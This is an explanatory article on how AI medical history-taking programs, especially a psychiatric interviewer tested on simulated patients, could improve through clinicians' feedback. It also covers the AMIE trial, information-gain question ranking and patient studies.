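# How AI Medical Interviewers Can Learn from Clinicians' Feedback

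## What is an AI medical interviewer, and what does it mean for one to learn from clinicians?

An AI medical interviewer, or AI interviewer for short, is a conversational program that takes a patient's history for a clinician. The patient types or speaks, usually before an appointment, and the program chooses the next question. The clinician then receives a transcript, a summary or both. Several research groups have tried such programs with patients. A newer idea is that the clinicians who read the summaries could teach the program to interview better, roughly as senior doctors teach junior ones.

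Suppose a 27-year-old office worker has a first appointment at a psychiatric clinic. While she waits, an AI interviewer asks what brings her in. She writes that she keeps making mistakes at work, misses deadlines, puts off the housework and feels guilty and lonely. The program asks about her mood, sleep, appetite and worries. Half an hour later, a psychiatrist opens the summary, which lists depression as the most likely problem. She sees that the program never asked what the patient was like at school. Trouble with attention that goes back to childhood would suggest attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), so the psychiatrist asks the question herself.

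*Toward Flexible Psychiatric History-Taking and Visualization* (Jung, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI interviewer for first psychiatric appointments. The researchers tested it on simulated patients, which are language models that play patients from written profiles. When the profile described ADHD, the interviewer tended to ask about depression or anxiety first. One simulated patient wrote, "I often miss important deadlines, which makes me feel guilty toward my coworkers." Guilt and exhaustion are also signs of depression, and the interviewer's questions shifted toward it. Jung and colleagues suggest asking about the patient's childhood development, because inattention and hyperactivity typically begin in childhood.

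Another patient with the same complaint will use the same program on Monday. What would have to happen before then for the program to ask that patient about school?

### What a history is for

A medical history is the patient's account of the present problem and of their earlier illnesses, medicines, family, work and home. *Digital Tools Designed to Obtain the History of Present Illness From Patients*, a review of history-taking software, suggests that a thorough account of the present illness is enough to diagnose perhaps 80% of medical conditions, though this is a rough estimate. Interruptions and time pressure often keep doctors from getting such an account.

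Physicians, like software, miss questions. *Preserving Patient Stories*, a legal and ethical review, lists what physicians most often overlook in its authors' clinical experience, starting with mental health, followed by sexual history, inherited disease, social circumstances and over-the-counter drugs. *Underutilization of information and knowledge in everyday medical practice* (Zakim, Braun and colleagues, 2008) compared physicians' histories with a computer program's for 45 patients admitted to a hospital in Stuttgart, and concluded that a computer can collect the more complete and detailed history. The study used a small convenience sample.

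Psychiatry relies on the patient's history more than most specialties do, because it has few objective tests for checking what a patient says. Clinics use questionnaires, such as the PHQ-9 for depression, that give every patient the same items in the same order. This makes the scores comparable, but a clinician still has to establish in conversation how long the symptoms have lasted, how severe they are and what they stop the patient from doing. In an interview, each answer can change the next question. One clinician whom Jung and colleagues consulted described starting with one hypothesis and changing direction when a patient mentions something unexpected.

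There is a formal way to put this. Zhi, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinventing Clinical Dialogue*, a survey of conversational systems in medicine, treat the patient's true condition as hidden and each answer as noisy evidence about it. Leaving out a term for changes in the patient's condition during the conversation, their rule for updating a belief comes to this:

new belief in a diagnosis ∝ (probability of this answer if the diagnosis is right) × (old belief)

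Suppose the evidence so far favours depression over ADHD by 60% to 40% for the office worker. (These numbers are only illustrative, and they ignore the fact that many people have both.) If she says that she cannot concentrate, and people with either condition are about equally likely to say so, the odds stay at 60 to 40. But suppose she says her teachers complained about her attention when she was eight, and someone with ADHD is four times as likely to give this answer as someone with depression. The weights become 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for ADHD and 0.6 for depression, so the probability of ADHD rises from 40% to about 73%. The psychiatrist in the example noticed that the interview lacked a question of this second kind. A language model need not do this calculation, but the calculation shows why even a long interview can fail to tell the two conditions apart.

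In many hospitals, two people already share the work of interviewing a patient. Clinicians in South Korea interviewed by Jung and colleagues said that a psychiatric resident, who is still training under supervision, takes the history first. The attending psychiatrist, who is fully qualified, then uses the resident's findings in the diagnostic interview. First interviews often last only about 30 minutes, and these clinicians thought an AI system could take over some of the resident's preliminary questioning, but they wanted a human to make the diagnosis. Dividing the interview between resident and attending also trains the resident, who hears from the attending what the history lacked and can try to do better with the next patient.

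### From decision trees to language models

Computers have questioned patients for about sixty years. *The Role of Health Kiosks in 2009*, a review of computer terminals for patients, credits Slack and colleagues with pioneering the practice in 1966 and adds that few later systems became part of routine care. One reason was tedium, since patients in the 1980s often had to answer dozens or even hundreds of questions. Developers cut the number in the early 2000s, but the tools still did not become common, perhaps because they worked poorly with the electronic health records that hospitals were then adopting.

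Most of these programs were rule-based, which means that people wrote every question and the conditions for asking it in advance. CLEOS, a history-taking program built by Swedish and other researchers, shows how large such a program can get, though it could still in principle be drawn on paper.

*Computerized Self-Reported Medical History Taking to Support Early Rule Out*, a 2026 analysis of patients with chest pain, describes a program whose decision trees have more than 17,000 decision points. Patients answer mostly by choosing yes, no or an item from a list, and their answers determine the next branch. A clinician who finds a question missing from such a program can ask its makers to add a branch, and anyone can then check that the branch is there. But a patient whose story fits none of the options has little room to tell it.

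In *The AI Will See You Now*, Hong, Smith and Lin (2022) tested a conversational system built shortbefore language models became widespread. Between February and April 2021, 20 patients of a family medicine clinic in Northern California spoke with Genie, an on-screen character from the company SOAP Health. Genie read questions aloud on 25 topics, including family illness and access to food and transport, and patients replied by speaking or by clicking an option. Most interviews took 30 to 45 minutes. Sixteen patients agreed that the system could help their doctor understand their health better, but patients disagreed about how much effort it took and whether AI should conduct medical interviews at all. The median age was 41 among those who found it quick to learn and 61 among those who did not.

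The study measured only patients' opinions, so it does not show whether Genie's histories were good. Nineteen of the 20 participants had a university degree. SOAP Health partly funded the study, though Hong and colleagues state that the company had no role in preparing the manuscript. The study design did not include corrections from clinicians.

By 2024, researchers were testing interviewers that could write their own questions. In *Walk in Patient's Perspectives on Intake Chatbots* (2024), 33 walk-in clinic patients chatted with either a language model or medical professionals posing as a chatbot. Patients received the two equally well. The number of follow-up questions affected how thorough they found the chatbot.

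In a later, larger trial in Boston, 100 adults chatted with AMIE, Google's experimental medical interviewer, up to five days before an urgent care visit (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*). Their doctors received the transcript and a summary.

### What there is to change inside the software

A language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time by estimating which piece is likely to come next. Its estimates depend on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training the program on a great deal of text. The weights stay fixed after training ends, so a conversation with a patient does not change them.

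The prompt is the text that the model receives before it writes a reply. In an AI interviewer, it normally contains standing instructions from the developers ("ask one question at a time") and the conversation so far. Developers can change the interviewer's behaviour by editing the instructions, without changing the model's weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training, for instance on a collection of good interviews. The version of AMIE used in the Boston trial ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, with no fine-tuning for medicine. Its developers adapted it by rewriting its prompts and the phases of its conversation.

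Stored memory is information that the surrounding software saves outside the model and puts into a later prompt. Zhi and colleagues point out that without it, a language model is "stateless" and treats each encounter as a separate episode. The program seems to remember everything within one conversation only because the software resends the earlier messages with each new one.

The psychiatrist's point about school could go into the instructions, into a stored note or, through fine-tuning, into the weights. All three are harder to check than a new branch in a decision tree. A model may fail to follow the instruction in some conversations, so someone has to test the model.

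Developers often do this first with stand-ins for patients, either simulated patients or patient actors. Simulated patients are cheap and available in any number, and using them spares sick people from bad questions. A patient actor is a person who plays a scripted case, as in medical students' practical examinations. Google tested AMIE with such actors before the Boston trial. Real patients are less predictable than either kind of stand-in, so a good result with stand-ins is a reason to run a clinical study but cannot replace one.

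### Oversight, feedback and learning

Keeping a clinician "in the loop" can mean oversight, feedback, or learning. Oversight means a clinician checks the current case. Feedback means the clinician reports, to a person or a system, what was wrong with the interview. Learning means later interviews change because of that feedback.

In the opening example, the psychiatrist read the summary, noticed the gap and asked about school. That was oversight, and it worked for this patient. If the psychiatrist had also typed "ask adults with concentration problems about childhood" into a comment box, that would have been clear and correct feedback. But if the comment went into a file that nobody opened, the model would start the next interview with the same instructions and weights, and the next patient's summary would probably have the same gap. This could continue for a year, with a careful psychiatrist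 catching the omission every time.

The Boston trial had high-quality oversight and feedback. A physician watched each chat live on a shared screen, ready to stop it, and afterwards corrected any errors with the patient. (In other designs, oversight is asynchronous, so a physician reviews the interview later but before any diagnosis or advice reaches the patient.) No chat had to be stopped. Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google's special chatbot shows a strong future* reports that, in the version of the study published in *The Lancet*, supervisors caught one hallucination, a false statement made up by the model, and added missing clinical information in five conversations. A panel of physicians also graded the 98 chats whose patients went on to see their doctor. It judged the family history inadequate in four cases, the past medical history in two and the medication history in one.

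These faults are of the same kind as the unasked question about school, and experts recorded them. The researchers used the grades to measure AMIE's quality but did not test whether giving them to the system would improve its next interview. Halfway through, after 50 conversations, they replaced the model with a faster one, Gemini 2.5 Flash, because responses were slow. Later interviews may well have differed, but not because of any clinician's correction, so this was not learning from clinicians either.

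However, Brodeur and colleagues report that before the trial they shaped AMIE's prompts through extensive feedback from clinical experts and practice conversations with simulated patients. Progressive learning here means repeated changes to an interviewer's later behaviour in response to clinician feedback, so this process counts even though engineers made the changes by hand.

Adapting within a single conversation is different from learning from clinicians. AMIE keeps a running list of possible diagnoses and missing information, and uses it to choose its questions. Jung and colleagues' interviewer revises its plan after each answer. Both adapt to the current patient, but an interviewer can do this very well and still make the same mistake with every patient who has ADHD.

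In *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, a post about the Boston trial, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) compare the trial's oversight to the supervision of clinicians in training, who see patients under a senior doctor and get feedback. The comparison fits the supervision better than the feedback, because a trainee can apply feedback to the next patient unaided, whereas an AI interviewer needs someone to have built a way for it to learn from it. Jung and colleagues have such a method in mind when they propose that the interviewer become a "coachable apprentice" that develops under expert guidance while clinicians keep judgment and accountability.

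Even when feedback reaches the interviewer, it does not always improve the interview. If the psychiatrist's comment is added to the instructions and Monday's patient is asked about school, the interviewer has learned something. But the interview still lasts 30 minutes, so if a patient's problem really is depression, a few minutes on school reports may leave no time for a question about appetite or sleep. The psychiatrist will only find out if somebody looks at those interviews too.

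## What did the study behind the "coachable apprentice" proposal test?

Jung and colleagues ran their psychiatric interviewer on 1,440 simulated patients and asked 19 clinicians to judge a selection of the interviews. They proposed the coachable apprentice afterwards, in response to the clinicians' comments. The interviewer they tested had no way to learn from a clinician, so the study is evidence about how well it interviews without coaching and what clinicians would want to change.

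### What six clinicians asked for

The researchers first spoke for an hour each with four psychiatrists and two clinical psychologists in South Korea. They found these clinicians through personal recommendations, which helps in reaching busy specialists but can produce a group who think alike. From the conversations they drew four design requirements:

1. The interviewer should follow the patient's answers, while keeping enough structure to cover the essentials.
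2. It should collect the essential information in the time available, usually about 30 minutes.
3. It should make talking easier for the patient, for instance by acknowledging a feeling that the patient has described.
4. It should summarise the interview for the clinician, who makes the diagnosis.

The interviewer has to meet all these requirements in the same half hour. If it follows every turn in a patient's story, it may run out of time before it asks about the symptoms a diagnosis depends on. Sympathetic remarks take time too. One of the six clinicians said some patients have so much to tell that they feel frustrated when the session ends.

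None of the requirements concerned learning from feedback. The closest thing was one clinician's remark that an ideal AI would ask "the questions we want".

### How the interviewer chooses its next question

The interviewer works from a knowledge base that the researchers compiled from DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. It lists the symptoms of five conditions: major depressive disorder ("depression" below), generalized anxiety disorder ("anxiety"), post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), ADHD and insomnia. It also lists six areas of daily life that an illness can make difficult, such as self-care, work and getting along with people. These come from a World Health Organization questionnaire.

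During an interview, the program repeats a loop of four stages: Ask, Evaluate, Check and Plan.

In the Ask stage, the program asks the patient a question. The opening question is broad ("What brings you here today?"), and later ones come from the plan. Before asking, the program may name what the patient is feeling, shorten a long account or put a muddled one in order.

In the Evaluate stage, the program checks whether the answer is relevant to the question, is clear, adds anything new, and goes into enough detail. If the answer falls short, the program asks up to two follow-up questions before moving on.

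In *A Comparative Analysis of Information Gathering by Chatbots, Questionnaires, and Humans*, Li, Tauseef and colleagues (2025) adapted the four tests from the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation. Their study took place at a walk-in clinic near Toronto and concerned general medicine rather than psychiatry. Forty-five patients with new symptoms answered questions from a fixed questionnaire, a chatbot running on GPT-4 or a health professional posing as a chatbot. The real chatbot asked far fewer follow-up questions than the professionals, especially after unclear answers. A separate stage for judging answers might correct this weakness, but Jung and colleagues did not measure how often their program followed up when it should have.

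In the Check stage, the program decides whether to stop the interview. It stops when the time limit is up, or earlier if it has collected enough symptoms and difficulties to account for the disorder it suspects. Stopping early saves time if the suspicion is right, but otherwise the interview could end with a well-documented case for the wrong disorder.

In the Plan stage, the program sorts the patient's answers into symptoms and difficulties in daily life. It compares them with the knowledge base, updates its list of suspected disorders and works out what it still needs to ask. It gives the highest priority to questions about the main complaint, including when it began and what set it off, followed by unconfirmed symptoms of the suspected disorders and then difficulties in daily life. The program also picks follow-up questions closely related to the patient's latest answer.

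Jung and colleagues illustrate the loop with a student who has been feeling down and drained every day and enjoys nothing. The program asks how this has affected school or work, and the student describes poor concentration, worse results, guilt and hopelessness. The program then asks about changes in sleep or appetite, and the student reports sleeping very badly and being unable to concentrate on anything.

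The student's earlier answers suggested depression. The program now adds anxiety to its list, looks up the symptoms of both disorders and finds four items it has not yet covered: excessive worry, appetite, concentration and self-care. It ranks worry highest and asks whether the student has ever had trouble with excessive worries.

The loop worked here, but not perfectly. Appetite is still missing because the program asked about sleep and appetite together, and the student answered only about sleep. Concentration is listed as missing even though the student has mentioned it twice. The program also has not added ADHD to its suspected disorders. The student may well have depression, but the psychiatrist noticed the same omission in the office worker's case.

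After the interview, the clinician sees a dashboard with the transcript beside a summary. Clicking on a symptom in the summary highlights the patient's words in the transcript. The dashboard also lists important items the program did not have time to collect. This could help a clinician fill gaps, but if the list follows the program's plan, it will leave out the symptoms of any disorder the program never identified as a possibility.

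### How complete were the simulated interviews?

The researchers created simulated patients with eight profiles. Five profiles had a single condition from the knowledge base, and three had depression combined with anxiety, PTSD or ADHD. Each profile came in six conversation styles: plain, verbose, upset, reserved, tangent (the patient wanders off the subject) and pleasing (the patient agrees too readily). Each of the 48 combinations had 30 patients, for a total of 1,440 interviews. All the patients were between 19 and 33 years old.

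GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, played both the interviewer and the patients. For each patient reply, it first generated the content from the patient's profile, then rewrote it in the assigned style. Replies were in Korean and limited to 50 words.

Two programs can finish a conversation much faster than a person could type it, so the researchers used a virtual clock. For each exchange, it counted 2.6 seconds for the interviewer's response, plus time for the patient to read the question at 238 words a minute, think for three to five seconds and type an answer at about 36 words a minute. At these rates, a 30-word question with a 50-word answer takes about 98 seconds. Half an hour therefore fits about 18 exchanges of that length, or about 39 if the answers are only 20 words long.

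The researchers then measured completeness, the share of a patient's essential items that the interviewer had collected by a given time:

completeness at time t = (essential items collected by time t) ÷ (all essential items for that patient)

The essential items are the main complaint with its onset and causes, the symptoms linked to the patient's condition, and the six areas of daily life. If a patient has 20 essential items and the interviewer has collected 15 after ten minutes, completeness at that point is 0.75.

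For plain-style patients with only insomnia, depression or anxiety, average completeness passed 0.90 within ten minutes. The other plain-style profiles took longer, and some never got there:

| Simulated patient's condition | Completeness after 30 minutes |
|---|---|
| PTSD | 0.98 |
| Depression with anxiety | 0.96 |
| Depression with PTSD | 0.86 |
| ADHD | 0.83 |
| Depression with ADHD | 0.78 |

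A score of 0.78 means the interviewer missed more than a fifth of the essential items. Lack of time probably explains part of the shortfall, because the interviewer has more items to collect from patients with two conditions. But time cannot explain all of it, because the interviewer scored lower with patients who had ADHD alone than with patients who had both depression and anxiety.

Completeness is a useful measure of coverage, but it weights every item equally, so missing a core symptom of depression lowers the score as much as missing a difficulty with housework. The score also does not measure whether the program suspected the right disorder. Jung and colleagues do not say who or what decided that an item had been collected, and they did not test any other interviewer, human or software, on the same patients for comparison.

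Conversation style made less difference than the patient's condition. Upset patients gave the least complete histories and, surprisingly, reserved patients gave the most complete. The six styles come from *Patient-Ψ*, in which Wang, Milani and colleagues (2024) built simulated patients for trainees in cognitive behaviour therapy to practise with. They classed the plain style as easy and the other five as harder, because trainees have to do more to get information from those patients.

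The virtual clock may explain why reserved patients did so well. Their short answers take little time to type, which leaves time for more questions. But a real patient who says little might hold back important facts however many questions the program asks. Jung and colleagues think the interviewer's completeness with simulated patients is probably an upper limit on its completeness with real ones.

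### Why did the ADHD interviews drift towards depression?

Jung and colleagues attribute the low ADHD scores to overlapping symptoms, such as the simulated patient's guilt about missed deadlines. The planning rules suggest how one such remark could redirect a whole interview. Once a patient mentions guilt, depression can join the list of suspected disorders, and its unconfirmed symptoms then get higher priority. The rule about following up on the latest answer may add more questions about guilt.

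The simulated patients had instructions to deny having any symptom outside their profile. A patient with only ADHD would answer "no" to many questions about depression, which would use up time that the program could have spent on ADHD. This problem was worst with upset patients.

In the slides for their conference talk, Jung and colleagues pair the question about childhood with another for patients who have trouble concentrating, which asks whether their mood or energy changes at the same time. A yes would point towards depression. They also recommend giving higher priority to questions that distinguish between disorders. These changes are sensible, but the researchers did not rerun the interviews to test them.

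The simulated patients may also have contributed to the problem. Jung and colleagues call them clinically validated, and generated their profiles with a method from *PSYCHE* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025). In that study, ten psychiatrists interviewed simulated patients and judged whether each feature, such as mood or sleep, matched the patient's profile. On average, 93% of the psychiatrists agreed that a feature matched.

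However, the psychiatrists checked only seven disorders, not including ADHD or insomnia, and none of the combined profiles that Jung and colleagues later used. Lee and colleagues also used GPT-4o, a larger model than GPT-4o-mini. Even with that model, all ten psychiatrists rejected the portrayal of a bipolar patient with a high risk of homicide. Lee and colleagues blamed this failure on OpenAI's restrictions on the model. So nobody had established that a language model could play a patient with ADHD convincingly. The scores could overstate the interviewer's weakness if the simulated patients sounded more depressed than real people with ADHD do, or understate it if real patients describe their ADHD even less clearly than the simulated ones did.

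### What did 19 clinicians think of the interviews?

The second part of the evaluation involved 12 psychiatrists and 7 clinical psychologists, who had 11.6 years of experience on average. In a 90-minute session, each clinician read five simulated interviews, looked at the dashboard and answered the researchers' questions. The interviews covered three single conditions and two combinations of conditions, each in a different conversation style.

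The clinicians scored each interview from 1 to 5 on a scale that Lee and colleagues had used for psychiatric chatbots. The average scores were 3.96 for process (whether the interview had a proper opening, middle and end), 3.84 for technique (whether the questions and responses helped the patient talk) and 3.69 for the information the interview provided for a diagnosis.

An interview scores 4 for information if it supports a first diagnostic impression but leaves too little to rule out other disorders. It scores 3 if it supports a first impression but the interviewer made no effort to rule out anything else. The average of 3.69 suggests that the clinicians usually had enough information to see a plausible diagnosis but not to exclude the alternatives. This fits the ADHD results, where the interviewer pursued one explanation and neglected another.

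These scores would mean more if the clinicians had also rated interviews by human trainees without knowing which were which. Instead, they compared the program with trainees they remembered. One likened it to a first-year resident who forms an initial impression and then sets out to confirm it. Another recalled missing many of the nine criteria for depression as a first-year, whereas the program seemed to cover at least eight. Eleven clinicians praised it for keeping a clear structure while adapting to the patient.

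Five clinicians thought the program missed emotional nuances or failed to draw out personal stories. One gave the example of a patient who shows signs of irritation. A good interviewer would explain that the questions are meant to help, but the program did not detect the irritation.

Of the 19 clinicians, 13 thought that the program's empathy resembled good clinical practice and eight said that long empathic responses were unnecessary when time was short, so at least two held both views. One clinician thought that if a patient says work has been tough, "That must have been difficult for you" is enough. Telling the patient that the experience must have deeply shaken their self-esteem could sound hollow, because the interviewer has only just met them.

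The clinicians disagreed most clearly about how the interviewer should use its half hour. Ten preferred breadth, covering as many symptoms and areas of life as possible. One argued that a first screening interview should miss nothing, since the clinician can explore the details later. Nine preferred depth, exploring fewer things more fully. One said that if a patient reports stress, what matters is the nature of the stress and how the patient interprets it. Another pointed out that the severity of depression depends on the patient's way of thinking and hope for the future as well as the number of symptoms.

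Both groups are reasonable, but 30 minutes is too short to satisfy them fully. Four clinicians suggested that the program compromise by covering the essentials and exploring selected symptoms in more depth. The 19 clinicians also disagreed about how deeply an AI interviewer should ask about suicide and trauma.

### How does this lead to a coachable apprentice?

Jung and colleagues conclude from the disagreement over breadth and depth that there is no single best way to conduct a psychiatric interview. An AI interviewer with one fixed strategy would therefore disappoint many clinicians who use it. The researchers propose that clinicians should be able to guide an AI interviewer's strategy, through a choice of modalities and with a defined scope, and that it should improve gradually as they do. They call it an apprentice rather than a partner because clinicians would neither hand over the work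 completely nor treat the program as an equal.

The near-even split is a good reason to make the interviewer adjustable but a weaker reason to make it learn, because each clinician could choose a "broad" or "deep" setting once. Some of the disagreement may also be about the purpose of the interview. The clinician who defended breadth was talking about screening, whereas others were thinking about diagnosing accurately or judging severity. Clinicians might disagree less if their clinic decided what the interview was for.

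Coaching has a clearer advantage when a clinician notices something the designers did not foresee. A menu is unlikely to include an option for asking adults with concentration problems about childhood until somebody notices that the question is missing. Adding that question corrects an error, so it should probably help every clinician's patients. A preference for depth is different, because it may suit one psychiatrist and annoy the next. The proposal covers both corrections and preferences, and the study gives examples of each, but the study does not show that clinicians can teach the interviewer either one.

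*Talking to AI Before Seeing a Doctor*, a May 2026 press release from KAIST, the university that led the study, uses "coachable apprentice" more loosely. It describes an AI that collects routine information while doctors make the final diagnosis and prescribe treatment. An AI interviewer that never changed could fill that role just as well.

The researchers don't report testing the coaching itself, which would have required changing the interviewer in response to the clinicians' comments and then running new interviews. They suggest that clinicians could use simulated patients to try out different ways of interviewing and compare the results.

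The study also did not show how the interviewer would perform in a clinic. No real patients took part, so it could not test whether patients would feel comfortable confiding in the program. The clinicians, who all practised in South Korea, read finished interviews and never used the system during a working day. The main experiment covered only five conditions and some of their combinations. Completeness was also generally high in additional simulations of bipolar disorder, panic disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder and social anxiety, but the researchers did not include schizophrenia, addiction or personality disorders.

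Researchers could first test coaching without real patients. Clinicians could read some of the ADHD interviews and correct the interviewer, and the researchers could then try it on new simulated patients. Some of these patients should have ADHD and others only depression, so that the researchers can check whether coaching makes the interviewer worse with the second group.

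## Which parts of an interview can a clinician adjust?

Besides making the program ask about school, a clinician might want it to skip certain questions, follow up more often, move faster or sound less effusive. Jung and colleagues count all of these changes as strategy. Their program had no such controls, but its virtual clock can be used to estimate roughly how much time each setting would take. The clock fits about 18 exchanges with 50-word answers into half an hour.

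### What the settings cost in half an hour

A clinician can make a question compulsory to ensure that the program asks it. One such question takes up little of the interview, but many can take up most of it. If six clinicians at the same clinic each add two questions for every patient, those questions use 12 of the 18 exchanges, leaving six in which the program can follow up on what the patient says.

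Forbidding a question leaves time in the interview for another one. A psychiatrist may also forbid a question, such as one about the details of an assault, because she would rather ask it herself. Another clinician reading the summary might mistake the missing answer for a "no", so the summary should list the forbidden questions.

The more follow-up questions the program asks, the fewer topics it can raise. In half an hour, it can raise 18 topics if it asks no follow-ups, but only six if it always asks the maximum of two per topic. The clinicians who split ten to nine over breadth and depth were in effect choosing between these two interviews. Both raise far fewer topics than the 72 symptoms on the program's full list, although one answer can cover several symptoms and no patient needs questions about all of them.

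Changing the order of the questions takes no extra time, but it affects which questions go unasked when time runs out. The program currently asks about difficulties in daily life last. A clinician who has to judge whether a patient can work might move those questions ahead of the ones about symptoms, but the interview could then end before the program has confirmed a diagnosis.

The clinician can also quicken the pace by having the program ask for short answers. The number of exchanges more than doubles when answers shrink from 50 words to 20. But a patient who answers in 20 words has little room to mention something that nobody thought to ask about.

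Changing the tone adds almost no time to the interview, since a plain question takes no longer to read than a formal one. A 20-word expression of sympathy takes about five seconds to read, so including one in all 18 exchanges would add 90 seconds, roughly the time one question takes. Typing adds more time if the patient responds with a longer answer, because every additional 20 words take over half a minute to type. Whether that extra time is wasted depends on what the patient writes.

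Jung and colleagues suggest that the program could balance some of these settings itself. It would compare the information it still lacks with the time left, then express less sympathy when it was behind and invite longer stories when it was ahead. This could go wrong with upset patients, who gave the least complete histories in the simulations. The program would often be behind with them, so it would express less sympathy to the people who most needed it. The researchers suggest also using emotional cues in the patient's words as a guide, though their program could not detect such cues reliably.

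### How can a program decide which question is worth asking?

A program with time for only a few more questions needs some way to rank them. One method uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If D is the patient's diagnosis and p(d) is the probability of each possibility, then

H(D) = − sum over diagnoses d of p(d) × log₂ p(d)

The result is in bits. Two equally likely diagnoses have an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain diagnosis has an entropy of 0. The expected information gain of a question q is the amount by which its answer should reduce the entropy on average:

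IG(q) = H(D) − sum over answers a of P(a|q) × H(D|a)

Here P(a|q) is the probability of getting answer a to question q, and H(D|a) is the entropy that remains after that answer.

Suppose the office worker has either ADHD or depression, the two are equally likely, and the program can ask one of two questions. (All numbers in this example are invented.) The first question is whether her teachers complained about her attention. The probability that she says yes is 80% if she has ADHD and 20% if she has depression. A yes therefore raises the probability of ADHD to 80%, and a no lowers it to 20%. Either answer reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0.722 bits, so the question gains 0.278 bits.

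The second question is whether she often misses deadlines. Three-quarters of patients would say yes, including 90% of those with ADHD and 60% of those with depression. A yes raises the probability of ADHD only to 60% and leaves 0.971 bits of uncertainty, while a no lowers it to 20% and leaves 0.722 bits. On average, 0.75 × 0.971 + 0.25 × 0.722 = 0.909 bits remain, so the gain is about 0.091 bits.

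The school question is three times as informative. But suppose it takes four minutes, because the patient has to think back and explain, whereas the deadlines question takes one:

| | School question | Deadlines question |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 0.278 bits | 0.091 bits |
| Time needed | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| Gain per minute | 0.070 bits | 0.091 bits |
| Gain per minute if the clinician doubles the weight of the school question | 0.139 bits | 0.091 bits |

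The deadlines question ranks first by gain per minute. This ranking makes sense if the program has other quick, useful questions for the remaining three minutes. Otherwise, it should spend all four minutes on school.

The last row of the table shows how a clinician could reverse the order again. Any weight above about 1.3 would put the school question first again. A clinician who moves the slider only from 1 to 1.2 would see no change and might conclude that the slider doesn't work. Making the question compulsory is blunter than changing its weight, but more predictable. The program sets aside four minutes for it, however the formula ranks it, and ranks the other questions for the remaining 26 minutes.

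### A system that uses entropy

*Ask Patients with Patience* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical chatbot, APP, that chooses questions in roughly this way. After each answer, a language model estimates the probability of each possible disease, using the MSD Manual, a standard medical reference. It then writes five candidate questions and two to five possible answers to each, and estimates how likely a patient with each disease would be to give each answer. APP chooses the question that should leave the lowest entropy. Since all five candidates start from the same uncertainty, this should also be the question with the highest information gain.

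However, the equations printed in the paper combine the imagined answers first and calculate the entropy afterwards. If the imagined answers covered everything a patient could say, combining them would give back the original probabilities, and all questions would get the same score. In the example above, the school and deadlines questions would both leave 1 bit. Anyone building a similar system should calculate the entropy for each answer separately and then take the average.

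Zhu and colleagues tested APP on 100 simulated patients based on real online consultations. Three experts scored the diagnoses from 0 to 5. After six rounds of questions, APP averaged 3.59. DeepSeek-v3, the language model it runs on, averaged 3.17 on its own. But APP already led 3.35 to 3.08 before either asked a follow-up question, so well over half of its final lead probably came from something other than its choice of questions, such as the medical manual.

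APP's entropy also fell from 2.46 to 1.22 over five rounds, whereas DeepSeek-v3's fell only from 2.48 to 2.31. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the entropy is calculated from the model's own estimates. Entropy also falls when a program assigns increasing probability to the wrong diagnosis, which is a real risk for an interviewer that tends to mistake ADHD for depression.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that APP looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a better sequence of questions. Its formula has no term for time or for a clinician's priorities. Developers can also use information gain as a reward when they train a model.

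### What does the formula leave out?

The most serious thing that information gain leaves out is danger. If patients with either of two disorders are equally likely to have suicidal thoughts, a question about those thoughts has an information gain of zero, because the answer cannot tell the disorders apart. Yet the answer may determine whether the patient can safely go home. Jung and colleagues recommend giving extra weight to questions about risk, but zero times any weight is still zero. A program that ranks questions by information gain needs either a separate score for danger or a rule that makes these questions compulsory.

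The formula also assumes that how a program asks a question doesn't affect the answer. A patient who finds the program cold may deny drinking, and the program will update its probabilities using a false answer. A few sentences that provide no information about the diagnosis may make later answers more truthful.

Finally, the patient may want something from the appointment other than a diagnosis. The office worker may mainly want to know whether she will lose her job. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared AI agents designed to prepare patients for an appointment with an ordinary chatbot. Afterwards, 73.8% of those who used the preparation agents felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those who used the chatbot, and 81.4% felt confident that they knew what to ask, compared with 67.1%.

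It is less clear whether this changed the appointments. Among the 59 participants who had seen a clinician and answered a survey two weeks later, 71.7% of the first group and 69.2% of the second had raised the topics they had prepared. Only 13 of the 59 had used the ordinary chatbot, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference. Still, asking "What do you most want to discuss?" takes one exchange, and feeling prepared has some value for a nervous patient.

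### What did patients notice?

*Beyond the Waiting Room* (Li, Gross and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on follow-ups and empathy. The study involved 33 walk-in clinic patients near Toronto in the summer of 2023. Sixteen chatted with GPT-4 and 17 with a medical professional posing as a chatbot. Both interviewers used the same 15-question script and had instructions to ask one question at a time and follow up on vague answers.

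The professionals asked far more follow-up questions than GPT-4, with 3.0 per patient against 0.4 in one of the paper's counts and 3.4 against 1.3 under a different classification. All 17 professional-led chats included a follow-up about symptoms, but none of the 16 GPT-4 chats did. Twelve of the professional-led chats included one about medication, compared with one of the GPT-4 chats. One patient told GPT-4 that their mother had several allergies and was surprised that it did not ask which ones.

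Patients still rated the two about equally, so the researchers' conclusion that follow-ups made the interview seem more thorough rests on patients' comments and the transcripts. The study did not vary the number of follow-ups while keeping everything else the same, so it does not show how many a clinician should ask for. It is also unclear whether the extra answers helped the doctors. Some patients wanted fewer questions, including one who had come about a simple matter and saw no reason to go through past surgeries and health history.

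The professionals were also better at ordering their questions. When a patient had several problems, they could finish asking about one before starting on the next. GPT-4 asked one patient to rate the severity of three symptoms at once and got back a single number, which could have referred to any of them.

The empathy results suggest that a single control from "less" to "more" would be too crude. GPT-4 thanked or praised patients 8.3 times per conversation, compared with 6.6 for the professionals, and used phrases such as "I see" more than twice as often. But the professionals expressed compassion, such as saying they were sorry to hear about a problem, about twice as often as GPT-4. Some patients found GPT-4's remarks fake or tiresome. One patient who was thanked for being honest wondered whether the program suspected them of hiding alcoholism. Li, Gross and colleagues recommend that a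 chatbot show appreciation when a patient shares something uncomfortable, rather than after every reply.

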